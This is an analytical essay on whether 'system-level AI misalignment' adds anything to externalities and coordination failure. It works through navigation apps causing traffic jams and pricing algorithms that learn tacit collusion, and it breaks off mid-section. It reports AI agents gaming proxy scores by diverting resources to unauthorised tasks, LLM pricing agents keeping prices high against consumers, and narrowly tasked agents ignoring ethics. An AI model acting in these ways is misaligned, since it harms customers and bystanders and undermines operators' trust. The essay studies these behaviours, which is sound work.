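# Whether system-level AI misalignment adds anything to externalities and coordination failure

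## What the terms mean and how to test the claim

System-level misalignment is a situation in which AI systems, people and institutions together produce outcomes contrary to human interests, whether or not any single AI system departs from the intentions of its operator, the person or organisation it acts for. The idea grew out of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, which has mostly dealt with one system at a time. Some AI safety researchers count it as a further kind of misalignment when many systems each obey their operators and people still end up worse off. For about a century, economists have studied unintended harms under names such as externality and market failure, so an economist could reasonably ask what the newer term adds.

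*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), warns that safe agents do not automatically make a safe collective. This observation, which underlies the term "system-level misalignment", is easy to accept. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports an experimental example. In its consultancy scenarios, agents given a narrow job, such as a financial projection, did it without considering the ethics of the proposal, while a single agent given the whole problem always reasoned about the ethics. The paper compares these failures with those of human organisations, where information barriers and badly set local incentives cause trouble among well-meaning people. That comparison supports using the economic terms, externality and coordination failure, at least as much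 as it supports using the newer one. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) also accepts that a perfectly aligned individual can take part in harmful collective dynamics, but concludes that researchers should frame the problem as one of cooperation instead of alignment.

### The economists' terms

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone not involved in it, and that the decision-maker neither pays for nor gets paid for. For example, a neighbour who throws a loud party keeps the street awake and doesn't compensate anyone. Helbling's *What Are Externalities?* (2010), a primer for the International Monetary Fund, explains that most externalities are "technical", meaning that they change what other people can consume or produce, but the product's price does not reflect the effect. A firm that pollutes a river weighs only its own costs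 and returns, so it produces too much. The textbook correction is a tax equal to the damage each additional unit causes.

A pecuniary externality affects others only through prices or wages. When a second bakery opens on a street, for example, the first has to sell its bread for less. Economists usually see no need to correct such effects, because customers gain what the first baker loses, so total welfare need not fall. The distinction matters for AI because a fall in wages after automation is a pecuniary externality, which can greatly harm workers without being inefficient.

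An outcome is efficient here if it is Pareto efficient, meaning that no one can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. If two children swap stickers until neither wants another swap, the result is efficient even if one of them has nearly all the stickers. Efficiency doesn't depend on who has how much, so an efficient economy can still be bad for most of the people in it. A market failure is a market outcome that isn't efficient, so some change would benefit someone at nobody's expense. For example, a market fails in a small way when an orchard owner would gladly pay the beekeeper next door to keep one more hive, but nobody arranges the payment.

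In a collective action problem, each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. For example, when two boats fish the same bay, each crew gains by taking more than its share, but the stock runs down when both do. In a coordination failure, in the strict sense, all parties are stuck in a stable outcome when a better stable one exists. An outcome is stable if no party gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. For example, two shops on a quiet street close at five because evening customers come only if both are open, so an owner who stayed open alone would be paying staff to stand in an empty shop.

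The table gives invented payoffs for the two stories, with the first party's payoff first in each pair. Cooperating means keeping to one's share of the fish in one story and opening in the evening in the other.

| What the two parties do | Boats (collective action problem) | Shops (strict coordination failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the first cooperates | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |
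| Only the second cooperates | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Neither cooperates | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The games differ only in the payoff to a party that doesn't cooperate while the other does, which is 4 for a fishing crew and 1 for a shopkeeper. A crew does better by overfishing whatever the other crew does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so the only stable outcome is the bad one, where both overfish, and each crew has a reason to break any promise to hold back. Overfishing also lowers the other crew's payoff by 3 in either case, which is the externality. A fine of more than 1 on each crew that overfishes would end the problem. A shopkeeper does best to open if the neighbour opens (3 beats 1) and to close if the neighbour closes (1 beats 0), so both outcomes are stable. The shopkeepers don't need a fine, and a phone call may be enough for them to agree to open.

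Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, used the shopkeepers' pattern to explain whole economies. They called its source strategic complementarity, meaning that the more others do, the more each person gains by doing more. There can then be several equilibria, and often one is better for everybody.

Writers on AI use these words more loosely. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) applies "coordination failure" to agents that take too much from a shared resource, including cases where the agents' own incentives are the obstacle, as with the boats. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes simulated agents competing for limited computing power. It calls the result both a tragedy of the commons, the old name for the overuse of a shared resource, and a misalignment between individual incentives and collective well-being. Prompting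 the agents to put the system's rules ahead of their own task made the system more efficient but did not remove the problem. The paper instead suggests coordination mechanisms or hard constraints, roughly what an economist would have prescribed for the boats.

### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) is the most careful attempt to join the vocabularies of AI alignment and economics. Korinek and Balwit ask whose goals an AI system is supposed to serve. They use "direct alignment" to mean that a system does what its operator intends, and "social alignment" to mean that its effects suit society as a whole, including people other than the operator.

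Korinek and Balwit's examples show how direct alignment failures differ from social ones. Ted writes a program to screen résumés, wants it to be free of racial bias, and leaves race out of the training data. The program picks up correlates of race, such as names and addresses, and its choices are still biased. Ted did not get what he wanted, so direct alignment failed. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and carries on. He got what he wanted, so the failure is social. In another version, the polarisation dismays Mark, and Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of direct alignment because he set too narrow a goal. The two versions differ only in what Mark wanted, since the model and the damage are the same.

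Korinek and Balwit put externalities at the centre of the distinction. Their examples include surveillance, consumer manipulation, unfair discrimination, damage to democratic processes, and falling wages, which they label as pecuniary. Social alignment aims to "internalise" these effects, so that an AI system takes account of costs and benefits to everyone and not only to its operator. Their remedies include taxes and subsidies, the classic fix for externalities, which they say applies just as well here. So someone who calls a harm a failure of social alignment because it falls on outsiders has already used the economist's concept of an externality to identify it.

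The overlap is only partial. Two corporations in fierce competition, each improving its AI system and taking customers from the other, impose large negative externalities on each other. Korinek and Balwit still count the systems as aligned at the level of society, because society accepts lawful competition that benefits consumers. This classification depends on a judgement about what society would choose, which Pareto efficiency does not include. They illustrate such judgements with social welfare functions, formulas that score outcomes by the welfare of everyone concerned. One adds up all utilities with equal weight, and another depends only on the position of the worst-off person.

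Society cannot fully rank outcomes because people disagree and, as Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950, no general method short of dictatorship turns individual preferences into a complete and rational social ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ranking, in which an AI system violates social alignment when its choices go against something society generally agrees on. This lets people object to how outcomes are distributed, which the concept of an externality alone does not. It is a real addition, although Korinek and Balwit took it from welfare economics.

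### Alignment as a principal–agent problem

Economists also have a theory that applies to the relation between an operator and a system, called the principal–agent problem. It arises when someone who delegates a task (the principal) cannot fully observe or control a delegate (the agent) whose aims differ. For example, a homeowner who pays a builder by the day cannot easily tell careful work from slow work. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses this theory to describe the alignment problem, but argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work badly on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and that operate at unprecedented speed and scale. If so, economics can describe the problem well but offer poor remedies for it.

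The conflict of aims also has a different source. Economists take the builder's goals as given and look for a contract that works around them, while alignment researchers try to choose the agent's goals. Korinek and Balwit think the gap is smaller than it looks, since programmers often have to work around a system they cannot freely rewrite, and parents and managers try to shape what people want.

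LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, sorts misalignment along three axes. The objectives axis concerns how well the measure a system optimises captures the intended goal. The information axis concerns what people can observe and verify. Economists distinguish hidden action, where the principal cannot see what the agent does, from hidden information, where the principal cannot judge the agent's abilities beforehand. LaCroix finds both in AI systems whose inner workings are opaque. The principals axis concerns whose interests count. Predictive policing goes wrong on all three axes. The stated goal is less crime, but the model learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where the police already patrol. More patrols then lead to more arrests, and the neighbourhoods that suffer most are the least able to get the model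 corrected.

The principals axis matters most to the question of whether "misalignment" adds anything. LaCroix allows the principal to be anyone the system affects, including people who never delegated anything to it, and concludes that a system can be aligned for one principal and misaligned for another. In standard economics, such a bystander is not a principal, and the harm done to her is an externality. Misalignment on this axis is therefore another name for an externality, at least where bystanders are concerned. The objectives and information axes describe problems that can arise between an operator and a system.

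It is possible to keep the two apart. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, does so in a model of an economy where each firm hands a stock of AI capacity, A, to an AI agent. The agent puts an amount b into an unauthorised task and leaves A − b for production. It chooses b to maximise

m(X) · Π(A − b) + f(b).

Here Π is the firm's profit and f(b) is a "proxy score", such as credit for passing an evaluation without solving the problem that people intended. X is the total diverted across all firms. As X rises, a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely, and m(X) is the share of profit that humans can expect to keep. The term f(b) represents misalignment in the narrow sense, because the owner places no value on the score. The externality arises through X, because investors in AI capacity take the probability of the common loss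 as given, although their choices together raise it.

The model can produce two equilibria, one with little diversion and high human consumption, the other with much diversion and low consumption. For the humans, being stuck in the second is a coordination failure in the strict sense. The model also qualifies the rule about bakeries. When all firms add AI capacity, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable at the margin, and the agents divert more, so an effect that works through prices does real damage. Pinter took illustrative parameter values from the answers of AI models, and the central values gave a single equilibrium with fairly low diversion, so the model is more useful for clarifying concepts than for estimating magnitudes. If f(b) is zero, the agents have no reason to divert anything, and the externality disappears too. The claim about system-level misalignment concerns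 the opposite case, where harm remains even though every agent is doing the work it was given.

### Three questions for every case

Whether an agent did its assigned task can depend on whether the task is defined before or after the results are known. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates two senses of "misalignment". In the narrower sense, a system's behaviour or objectives deviate from a specified target. The broader sense also includes behaviour that has harmful results, such as externalities. In this broader sense, "misalignment" becomes a catch-all explanation for failure, because nobody can observe intentions directly and almost any harm looks "unintended" after an accident. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm,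 a test based on results would make that system misaligned in retrospect, although it had done what people wanted at the time. Negligence law avoids such hindsight by judging an action on what was knowable when it was taken.

Großmann nevertheless argues that aligned agents can form harmful collectives, and that someone has to establish alignment afresh at each level of organisation. A strict definition for single systems therefore does not decide the dispute about many. For that, each case has to face the same questions:

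1. Does any AI system depart from a target its operator fixed beforehand?
2. Does the economic account explain the harm and why it persists?
3. Does the word "misalignment" predict something, or recommend a remedy, that this account does not?

If an AI system departed from its target, the case involves ordinary misalignment, perhaps along with an externality, and is weak evidence for a separate concept of system-level misalignment. The target may be an explicit instruction or a limit on what the agent may touch, but it must have been set before the harm occurred. Mark's dismay at polarisation is evidence of a departure only if he had ruled polarisation out before he saw it.

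"Externality" can also describe nearly any uncompensated harm to a bystander, so an economic explanation should identify what keeps the harm going. This could be a private gain, as with the boats, or an expectation about what others will do, as with the shops. Those causes call for different remedies. If neither is at work, or if the usual remedies depend on monitoring that nobody can carry out, there would be room for another concept.

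The hardest test of the word "misalignment" is whether it is needed to justify a remedy. Korinek and Balwit propose that society impose norms directly on AI systems as well as on their operators, and they note that a lending algorithm is easier to check for bias than the separate decisions of many loan officers. This specific advice came from thinking about alignment, but an economist might reach it through product standards. In that case, the word was useful for noticing the remedy but not necessary to justify it.

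## A navigation app that causes a traffic jam

In 2026, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, posted a fictional incident report about a traffic jam. In the story, a navigation app company has just released four changes. The app now slightly prefers routes with fewer turns, accounts for collisions that people mention on social media or in the app, steers drivers away from predicted congestion more aggressively, and shows fewer alternative routes. The company tested the changes on historical and simulated traffic, and most users in its trials liked each change on its own.

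On 14 January, seven collisions happen within half an hour on an icy road leading away from a ski resort. The shortest way round is a county road that can carry 400 vehicles an hour. The app checks that the county road has room before diverting cars, but it checks separately for each collision. It therefore sends up to 400 cars an hour onto the road for each of the seven, or up to 2,800 in all. The county road has no mobile reception, so the company gets no data from the cars stuck there and the app keeps sending more. In two hours, 5,000 vehicles turn onto a road that could have carried 800. The jam grows to 14 miles, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow.

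The commenter asks whether the jam happened because the software was "misaligned". In the narrow sense it was, because the company had set a limit before the storm that the app shouldn't divert more cars onto a road than the road can carry. A capacity check only makes sense if it covers all the diverted traffic, and the company's engineers would surely have agreed if asked in December. The software therefore broke the limit, even though it did exactly what its code specified, since no single collision diverted more than 400 cars.

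Programmers would call this a bug, and calling it one leads to the same fix, which is to add up the diversions onto each road. Economics adds little here. The harm fell largely on the app's own customers, so it was mostly not an externality. None of the seven calculations gained anything by ignoring the others, and one company ran them all, so it could correct them without bargaining with anyone. OpenAI likewise ran all the agents in a later case. The commenter also asks whether the company had a poor "alignment posture", meaning how developers test and understand their software. The company failed to track the total traffic from all the diversions, but "inadequate testing" describes that equally well.

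A simpler error caused a similar problem in Scotland in September 2026. Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road, as closed and sent drivers onto a winding single-track road without passing places. Clubic's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* describes motorhomes and a large coach on this road, where drivers who met oncoming traffic had to reverse. One resident's ten-minute drive took almost 45 minutes. Google blamed a technical problem and removed the false closures, but did not explain where they came from. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) also treats the episode as a software glitch. Calling it misalignment would not help anyone find the faulty data.

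### Jams without a bug

Navigation apps can also cause trouble when they work as designed. CBS News' *Piscataway, N.J. residents say traffic apps are disrupting their quiet neighborhood* describes Haywood Avenue, where local officials believe that apps send drivers down the street to save them a few minutes on the way to a highway. Cars block the driveways, and one resident waited more than 20 minutes to get out of hers. Nobody alleges a software fault. This is a plain externality, because the drivers save time in a way that harms the residents.

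Drivers impose externalities on each other in the same way. The economist Arthur Pigou discussed a case with two roads in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), and later writers simplified it to a short calculation. Suppose a wide road and a narrow road connect two towns. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it takes half an hour if half use it and a full hour if all do.

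A driver who thinks only of her own trip compares one hour with x hours. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and everyone spends 60 minutes. The average time, in hours, is

(1 − x) · 1 + x · x = 1 − x + x²,

which is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then spend 60 minutes on the wide road, the other half spend 30 minutes on the narrow one, and the average is 45. Nobody's trip is longer than before and half the trips are shorter, so the original outcome was not Pareto efficient.

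The drivers can't solve their problem with a phone call, as the two shopkeepers could. An agreement to keep to the best split wouldn't last, because anyone on the wide road could save half an hour by switching to the narrow one. This is a collective action problem, like that of the fishing boats, and the remedy is a toll. At the best split, one more driver on the narrow road delays the others there by a total of half an hour. A toll worth half an hour makes taking the narrow road equivalent to a drive of x + ½ hours, which equals the wide road's one hour exactly when x is one half.

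The toll by itself doesn't make the drivers better off, because those on the narrow road now spend 30 minutes driving and pay a toll worth another 30 minutes. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, which averages 15 minutes' worth of money per driver across both roads. If the government pays it out equally, every driver has the equivalent of a 45-minute trip instead of a 60-minute one.

*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) uses the standard measure of such waste, the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the worst stable outcome to the best possible one. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. That is the highest value possible when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, and the researchers who proved this limit took it as good news about self-interested driving. The ratio can be much higher when travel times rise more steeply. If the narrow road takes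 x¹⁰ hours, self-interested drivers still average 60 minutes, but the best split averages about 17. The county road in the incident report, which jams once traffic exceeds its capacity, is closer to this steeper case.

### When one company routes most drivers

In Pigou's example nobody chooses the 60-minute outcome, because each driver picks only her own road. A company that routes most of the drivers is in a different position. Suppose that its app directs 80% of them, that they all follow its advice, and that everyone else takes whichever road is faster. The company can then aim at different things, with these results:

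| What the app does | Share of drivers on the narrow road | Average for its users (minutes) | Average for other drivers | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each user the fastest route | 100% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Minimises its own users' total time | 60% | 48 | 36 | 45.6 |
| Minimises everyone's total time | 50% | 48.75 | 30 | 45 |

A company this large would remove almost all the waste just by looking after its own customers as a group. Economists would say it internalises the congestion its users cause each other. The larger its share of drivers, the more of the externality it takes into account.

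However, the app has a commercial reason not to do this. In the second row, it sends half of its users down the wide road, which takes 60 minutes, while the narrow road takes 36. Each user sent down the wide road could save 24 minutes by ignoring the advice or switching to a rival that offers everyone the fastest route. The app could alternate users between the roads so that each averages 48 minutes over many trips, but they would still be tempted to do this whenever it was their turn to take the wide road. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) reviews earlier models of this competition, including one in which drivers choose between navigation platforms and decide whether to follow their recommendations. In another, rival planners each minimise the travel time of their own drivers.

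The evidence suggests today's apps are closer to the first row. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) simulated three cities with varying shares of drivers using navigation services, and found that high adoption pushed vehicles onto fewer roads. It also describes Leonia, New Jersey, where in 2017 apps sent so many drivers from congested highways onto narrow streets that residents couldn't get out. A simulation depends on its assumptions about how drivers behave, and Leonia is a single town, so neither shows how common such harm is.

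Google tested the alternative in a six-month experiment in ten large American cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). It picked roughly 100 congested road segments in each city and, on alternating days, changed Google Maps to prefer other routes with similar travel times. The change altered the recommended route for under 2% of observed trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% across all affected segments, including those that received the extra traffic. Drivers who didn't use the app also benefited.

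These are small gains from a small intervention, and they come from Google's own account of its product. The diverted drivers' alternative routes took about as long, so the experiment doesn't show whether drivers would accept the 24-minute sacrifice in the table. It also doesn't show whether the app makes traffic worse than it would be without any app, because the comparison was with Google's usual routing. But it shows that the company can improve traffic for other people by changing its software. Arora and Kreidieh acknowledge that navigation products do not yet optimise routes for the system as a whole.

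In Korinek and Balwit's terms, an app that gives each user the fastest route can be directly aligned and still fail at social alignment. This description is useful in practice because a rule about routing has to reach only a few companies, while a toll has to reach every driver. An economist could arrive at the same rule, since law and economics has long recommended placing responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Pigou's roads had no such party, but the companies that run the apps now fill that role, and the economic account can explain this change.

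### Whether every jam is misalignment

If an app that gives people the fastest route is misaligned because a jam results, it is hard to see which jams wouldn't count as misalignment. Sartori (1970) called this problem conceptual stretching in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*. He was writing about political scientists who had begun comparing countries worldwide and needed their old vocabulary to fit the new cases. He distinguished a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its intension, the properties those things must have.

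A sound way to make a concept cover more cases is to drop some of its properties and keep the rest precise. In one of Sartori's examples, "civil service" only makes sense where there is a modern state, "administration" fits more societies, and "staff" fits more still. Each term has fewer requirements than the last, but they remain clear. Stretching a concept instead blurs its properties, so that we cover more "only by saying less", and say it less precisely. Sartori's minimum requirement was that a concept must exclude something. He complained that a school of political scientists explained politics through "groups" without ever specifying what was not a group. Their theory fitted everything, so nobody could test whether it was true.

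The narrow sense of "misalignment" can be generalised soundly or stretched too far. A sound generalisation would still require a target but let someone other than the operator set it, such as a legislature or a town. The stretched version requires no target, so any AI system with bad effects counts as misaligned. It then covers the faulty capacity check, the false closure of the A9, Haywood Avenue and Pigou's 60 minutes, although Pigou's drivers would lose the same time with paper maps. These problems need, in turn, a corrected program, better data, some protection for residents and a toll, so calling them all misalignment doesn't help anyone choose a remedy.

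This is the catch-all explanation that Großmann warns of, and nobody can test it separately, because the harm it is meant to explain is also the only evidence for it. Inferring misalignment from harm also misses any misaligned system that happens to do no damage. The invented app's capacity check was just as faulty on 13 January, when the roads were clear, as it was the next day. Someone judging the app by its results would have found nothing wrong until the second collision, when it could start sending up to 800 cars an hour onto a road that carries 400. But by the company's own limit, the app was defective from the day of its release, and a test with several simulated collisions on one road could have found the defect in time.

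Großmann adds that a test based on consequences has no natural end date. If the county reacted to the jam by closing the road every winter, and this saved more people over ten years than the jam hurt, the verdict on the software would depend on when someone applied the test.

### The reply, tested on the jam

Großmann names Gabriel and Keeling as users of the broad sense. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), they argue that aligning a system with human intentions, or making it helpful, honest and harmless, leaves out the need to justify its conduct to the people it affects. These people hold different values, so no single list of values will satisfy them all. Gabriel and Keeling therefore propose that AI systems should follow principles produced by a fair process. On this view, a system that causes harm is misaligned only if it treats people in a way that such principles wouldn't allow.

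*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a more concrete version, with four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. A system can be misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, for example by serving the user while creating negative externalities for society. The word "disproportionately" limits what counts as misalignment, so this version can pass Sartori's test.

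The broad sense, stated carefully, also picks out nearly the opposite traffic cases from the narrow one. The jam at the ski resort hurt the users, the company and the other people on the road. It favoured nobody, so it doesn't fit the broad sense at all, although it is the case where the software most obviously failed. Pigou's 60 minutes don't fit well either, because everyone loses equally. Haywood Avenue does fit, since the app saves drivers a few minutes and harms residents.

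The ski resort case could still count as misalignment under a wider definition of "system". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a social conception of alignment, in which the system includes the people and practices around the software, so failures can come from careless deployment or developers' moral blind spots. The company's missing traffic measure would qualify as careless deployment. But so would most industrial accidents, so Sartori's complaint would apply again.

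The fairness standard and the economist's efficiency standard can give different results on Haywood Avenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 drivers save three minutes each by using the street, while 40 residents lose 20 minutes each. The drivers gain 1,800 minutes in total and the residents lose 800. If everyone values a minute equally, the residents could not pay the drivers enough to stay away, so the outcome may well be Pareto efficient, with no market failure to correct. The residents can still object that nobody asked them and nobody compensates them. That objection counts under Gabriel and Keeling's approach but not under the efficiency test. Welfare economists can also account for it by giving more weight to people who lose a lot, but they can't get those weights from the efficiency test.

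Großmann accepts that a fair process is a more plausible target than a single correct set of values, but replies that this only moves the difficulty to deciding what makes a process fair. Piscataway has no such process. Its mayor is considering banning some left turns, but worries about pushing the traffic into another neighbourhood, whose residents would also need a say. According to CBS News, he also says state officials have contacted app companies such as Waze without success.

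If the town, the drivers and the companies did agree on a rule, such as keeping through traffic off residential streets unless it saves at least ten minutes, anyone could check an app against it before the next rush hour. That would meet Großmann's demand for a target fixed in advance, and "misaligned" would have a testable meaning even when the app did what its operator wanted. But the rule would not depend on software giving the directions, since residents would have the same complaint against a radio station that recommended their street every morning.

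## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

Many sellers now use software to set their prices. Chen, Mislove and Wilson found that by 2015 more than a third of the vendors in a sample of best-selling Amazon products had automated their pricing. In simulations, two pricing programs that each maximise their own owner's profit often settle on prices well above the competitive level, even though they aren't instructed to and can communicate only through their prices. Economists call this tacit collusion. Customers pay more because the sellers hold back from cutting prices, whereas Pigou's drivers lost time because none of them held back from using the narrow road.

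### How two programs can learn not to undercut

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every day. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each earns 10 if both choose the high price and 6 if both choose the low one. If only one chooses the low price, it takes most of the customers and earns 13, while the other earns 2. On any single day, a seller earns more with the low price whatever its rival does (13 instead of 10, or 6 instead of 2), so the sellers are in the same position as the crews of the two fishing boats.

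But the sellers meet again the next day. Suppose each answers a price cut with two days of low prices and then returns to the high one. A seller who undercuts earns 13, 6 and 6 over three days, a total of 25 instead of 30, so undercutting pays only if the seller is impatient. If each day of delay multiplies the value of a profit by δ, undercutting gains 3 today and loses 4δ + 4δ² over the next two days. The gain and the loss are equal when δ is one half, so only a seller with a lower δ would undercut.

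Nobody has to program this retaliation. Many of the early experiments used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of scores, one for each price in each situation. The situation is usually the pair of prices that the sellers charged last time. The program mostly picks the price with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random. It then updates the score of the price it picked:

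new score = (1 − α) · old score + α · (profit now + δ · best score in the next situation)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much one experience counts. Because of the last term, a rival's retaliation lowers the score of the price cut that provoked it. In the invented market, learning could go as follows:

1. Both programs pick prices at random, and now and then both pick the high price and earn 10.
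2. One program tries the low price while the other stays high, and earns 13.
3. The other program now faces a rival that has just cut its price. If the rival stays low, a high price earns 2 and a low price earns 6, so the program learns to answer a cut with a low price.
4. The cut now leads to poor days for the program that made it. The score for undercutting falls below the score for staying high, and the program stops undercutting.
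5. Random choices become rarer, and both programs stay at the high price.

The programs also have to learn to go back to the high price after a price war. Otherwise, prices would stay low after the first random cut.

Researchers measure the result with an index of profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit, here 6, is what each seller earns in the Nash equilibrium of a single day. Monopoly profit, here 10, is what each earns when their combined profit is as high as possible. If the sellers average 9, the profit gain is (9 − 6)/(10 − 6), or 75%.

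### What the experiments found

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs sell competing products in a simulated market, an experiment that much of the later work builds on. The programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last period, so each had 225 situations to consider and 3,375 scores to learn. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and nearly all ended with both programs keeping the same strategy for 100,000 periods in a row. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast the programs learned and how long they kept experimenting.

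In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the profit gain was 85%. When they forced one program to cut its price for a single period after both had settled, the other cut its price too, and prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven periods. From a shared price of 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 whether the original cut was large or small. The original cut typically cost the seller who made it 3–4% of its discounted profits and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Impatient programs colluded much less, as the invented example suggests. With δ at 0.35 instead of 0.95, the profit gain fell to 16%, only slightly above the 12% that the coarse list of prices could produce without collusion.

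The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. Even if each period lasted only a few minutes, that would take years, and few firms would wait that long.

Language models avoid this delay because they don't need training in the market first. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same kind of market. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and of its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation and no indication that the competitor was a computer.

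Fish and colleagues ran 21 sessions of 300 periods with each of two prompts, and both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. One prompt repeated that the agent should focus on profit, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. The other mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more, and prices and profits were lower. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with the first prompt, using GPT-5.2. Average profit was 27.19, about 43% of the way from the competitive level (22.29) to the monopoly level (33.75).

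Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) show in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that how a seller sets up the model also matters. They used a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and every customer buys the cheaper one. Agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price each period kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 periods ended up close to the lowest possible prices. When they changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices the most. They ran each variation only five times, and the results varied widely, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

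Collusion also gets harder with more sellers, as economic theory predicts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested this using agents based on a small DeepSeek model, with ten runs for each number of sellers. The table shows its results alongside those for Q-learning.

| Sellers | Profit gain with Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues) | Average rounds before language models sustained collusion (*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*) |
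|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 195 |
| 3 | 64% | 208 |
| 4 | 56% | 542 |
| 5 | not reported | no collusion within 1,000 |

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied local markets with two competing stations. Margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had (as summarised in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, 2026). This suggests that the programs' reactions to each other matter, because a single adopter should also have gained if the software only helped stations judge demand better. However, the researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations priced, and they couldn't look inside the programs to see whether these had learned to retaliate.

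### Learned retaliation or poor learning

High prices alone don't prove that programs have learned to retaliate. *Collusion by Mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2022) argues that high prices can come from programs that haven't explored enough. Suppose a program in the invented market tries the low price on a day when its rival also happens to go low. It earns 6 instead of 13, gives undercutting a poor score and rarely tries it again. If the same thing happens to the other program, both stay at the high price, although undercutting would have paid and neither was threatening to retaliate.

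Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, traced high prices to a similar weakness. Standard Q-learning updates only the score of the price the program charged. Programs that also updated the scores of all the other prices they could have charged learned to compete. Similarly, in tests by Bichler and colleagues, pairs of programs that could work out what every price would have earned reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods, while programs that learned only from their own results typically took several hundred thousand.

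Calvano and colleagues anticipated the objection that poor learning caused the high prices, and checked whether their programs could have earned more with different strategies. In about half of the sessions in their main setting, each program's strategy was an exact best response to the other's. Across all sessions, the average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2%. Programs with no memory, which can't retaliate, priced almost competitively. If poor learning had caused the high prices, removing memory shouldn't have made so much difference.

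In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced the high prices and the apparent punishment in the same market, then switched off the learning and ran further tests on the finished programs. They conclude that retaliation deters only a price cut that no profit-maximiser would choose, and that prices stay high because neither program tries the cuts that would be profitable. This conflicts with Calvano and colleagues' finding that almost no cut was profitable. The new paper dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

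Some high prices don't depend on sellers retaliating against price cuts. Bichler and colleagues found prices near the maximum when two copies of a program called UCB competed, although UCB learns only from its own profits, not its rival's price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices with even simpler software, which fits a wrong model of demand and then picks the best price for it. This can happen when a program ignores its competitor. If both sellers raise prices at about the same time, each loses few customers, and a program that doesn't account for the other's increase will estimate that price barely affects demand.

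The evidence for retaliation is more direct with language models, because researchers can change an agent's notes and rerun the market from that point. When Fish and colleagues replaced the agents' plans with sentences about avoiding a price war, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much. The researchers erased the agents' other notes in both tests, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Fear of a price war, or at least text that expresses it, is therefore part of the cause of the high prices. This doesn't show that the agents correctly predicted what their rivals would do.

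The dispute affects which remedy would work. If the programs have learned to retaliate, better learning won't lower prices. If they are stuck because they explored too little, better software may restore competition, but the sellers have no reason to want it. Although each program misses a chance to earn more at its rival's expense, both sellers earn more than they would if both programs took every such chance.

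### Who is misaligned with whom

The pricing programs mostly did what their operators asked. They were instructed or coded to maximise profit, and profits were high. A program that misses profitable price cuts falls short of that target, but it does so through incompetence, which happens to benefit the owner.

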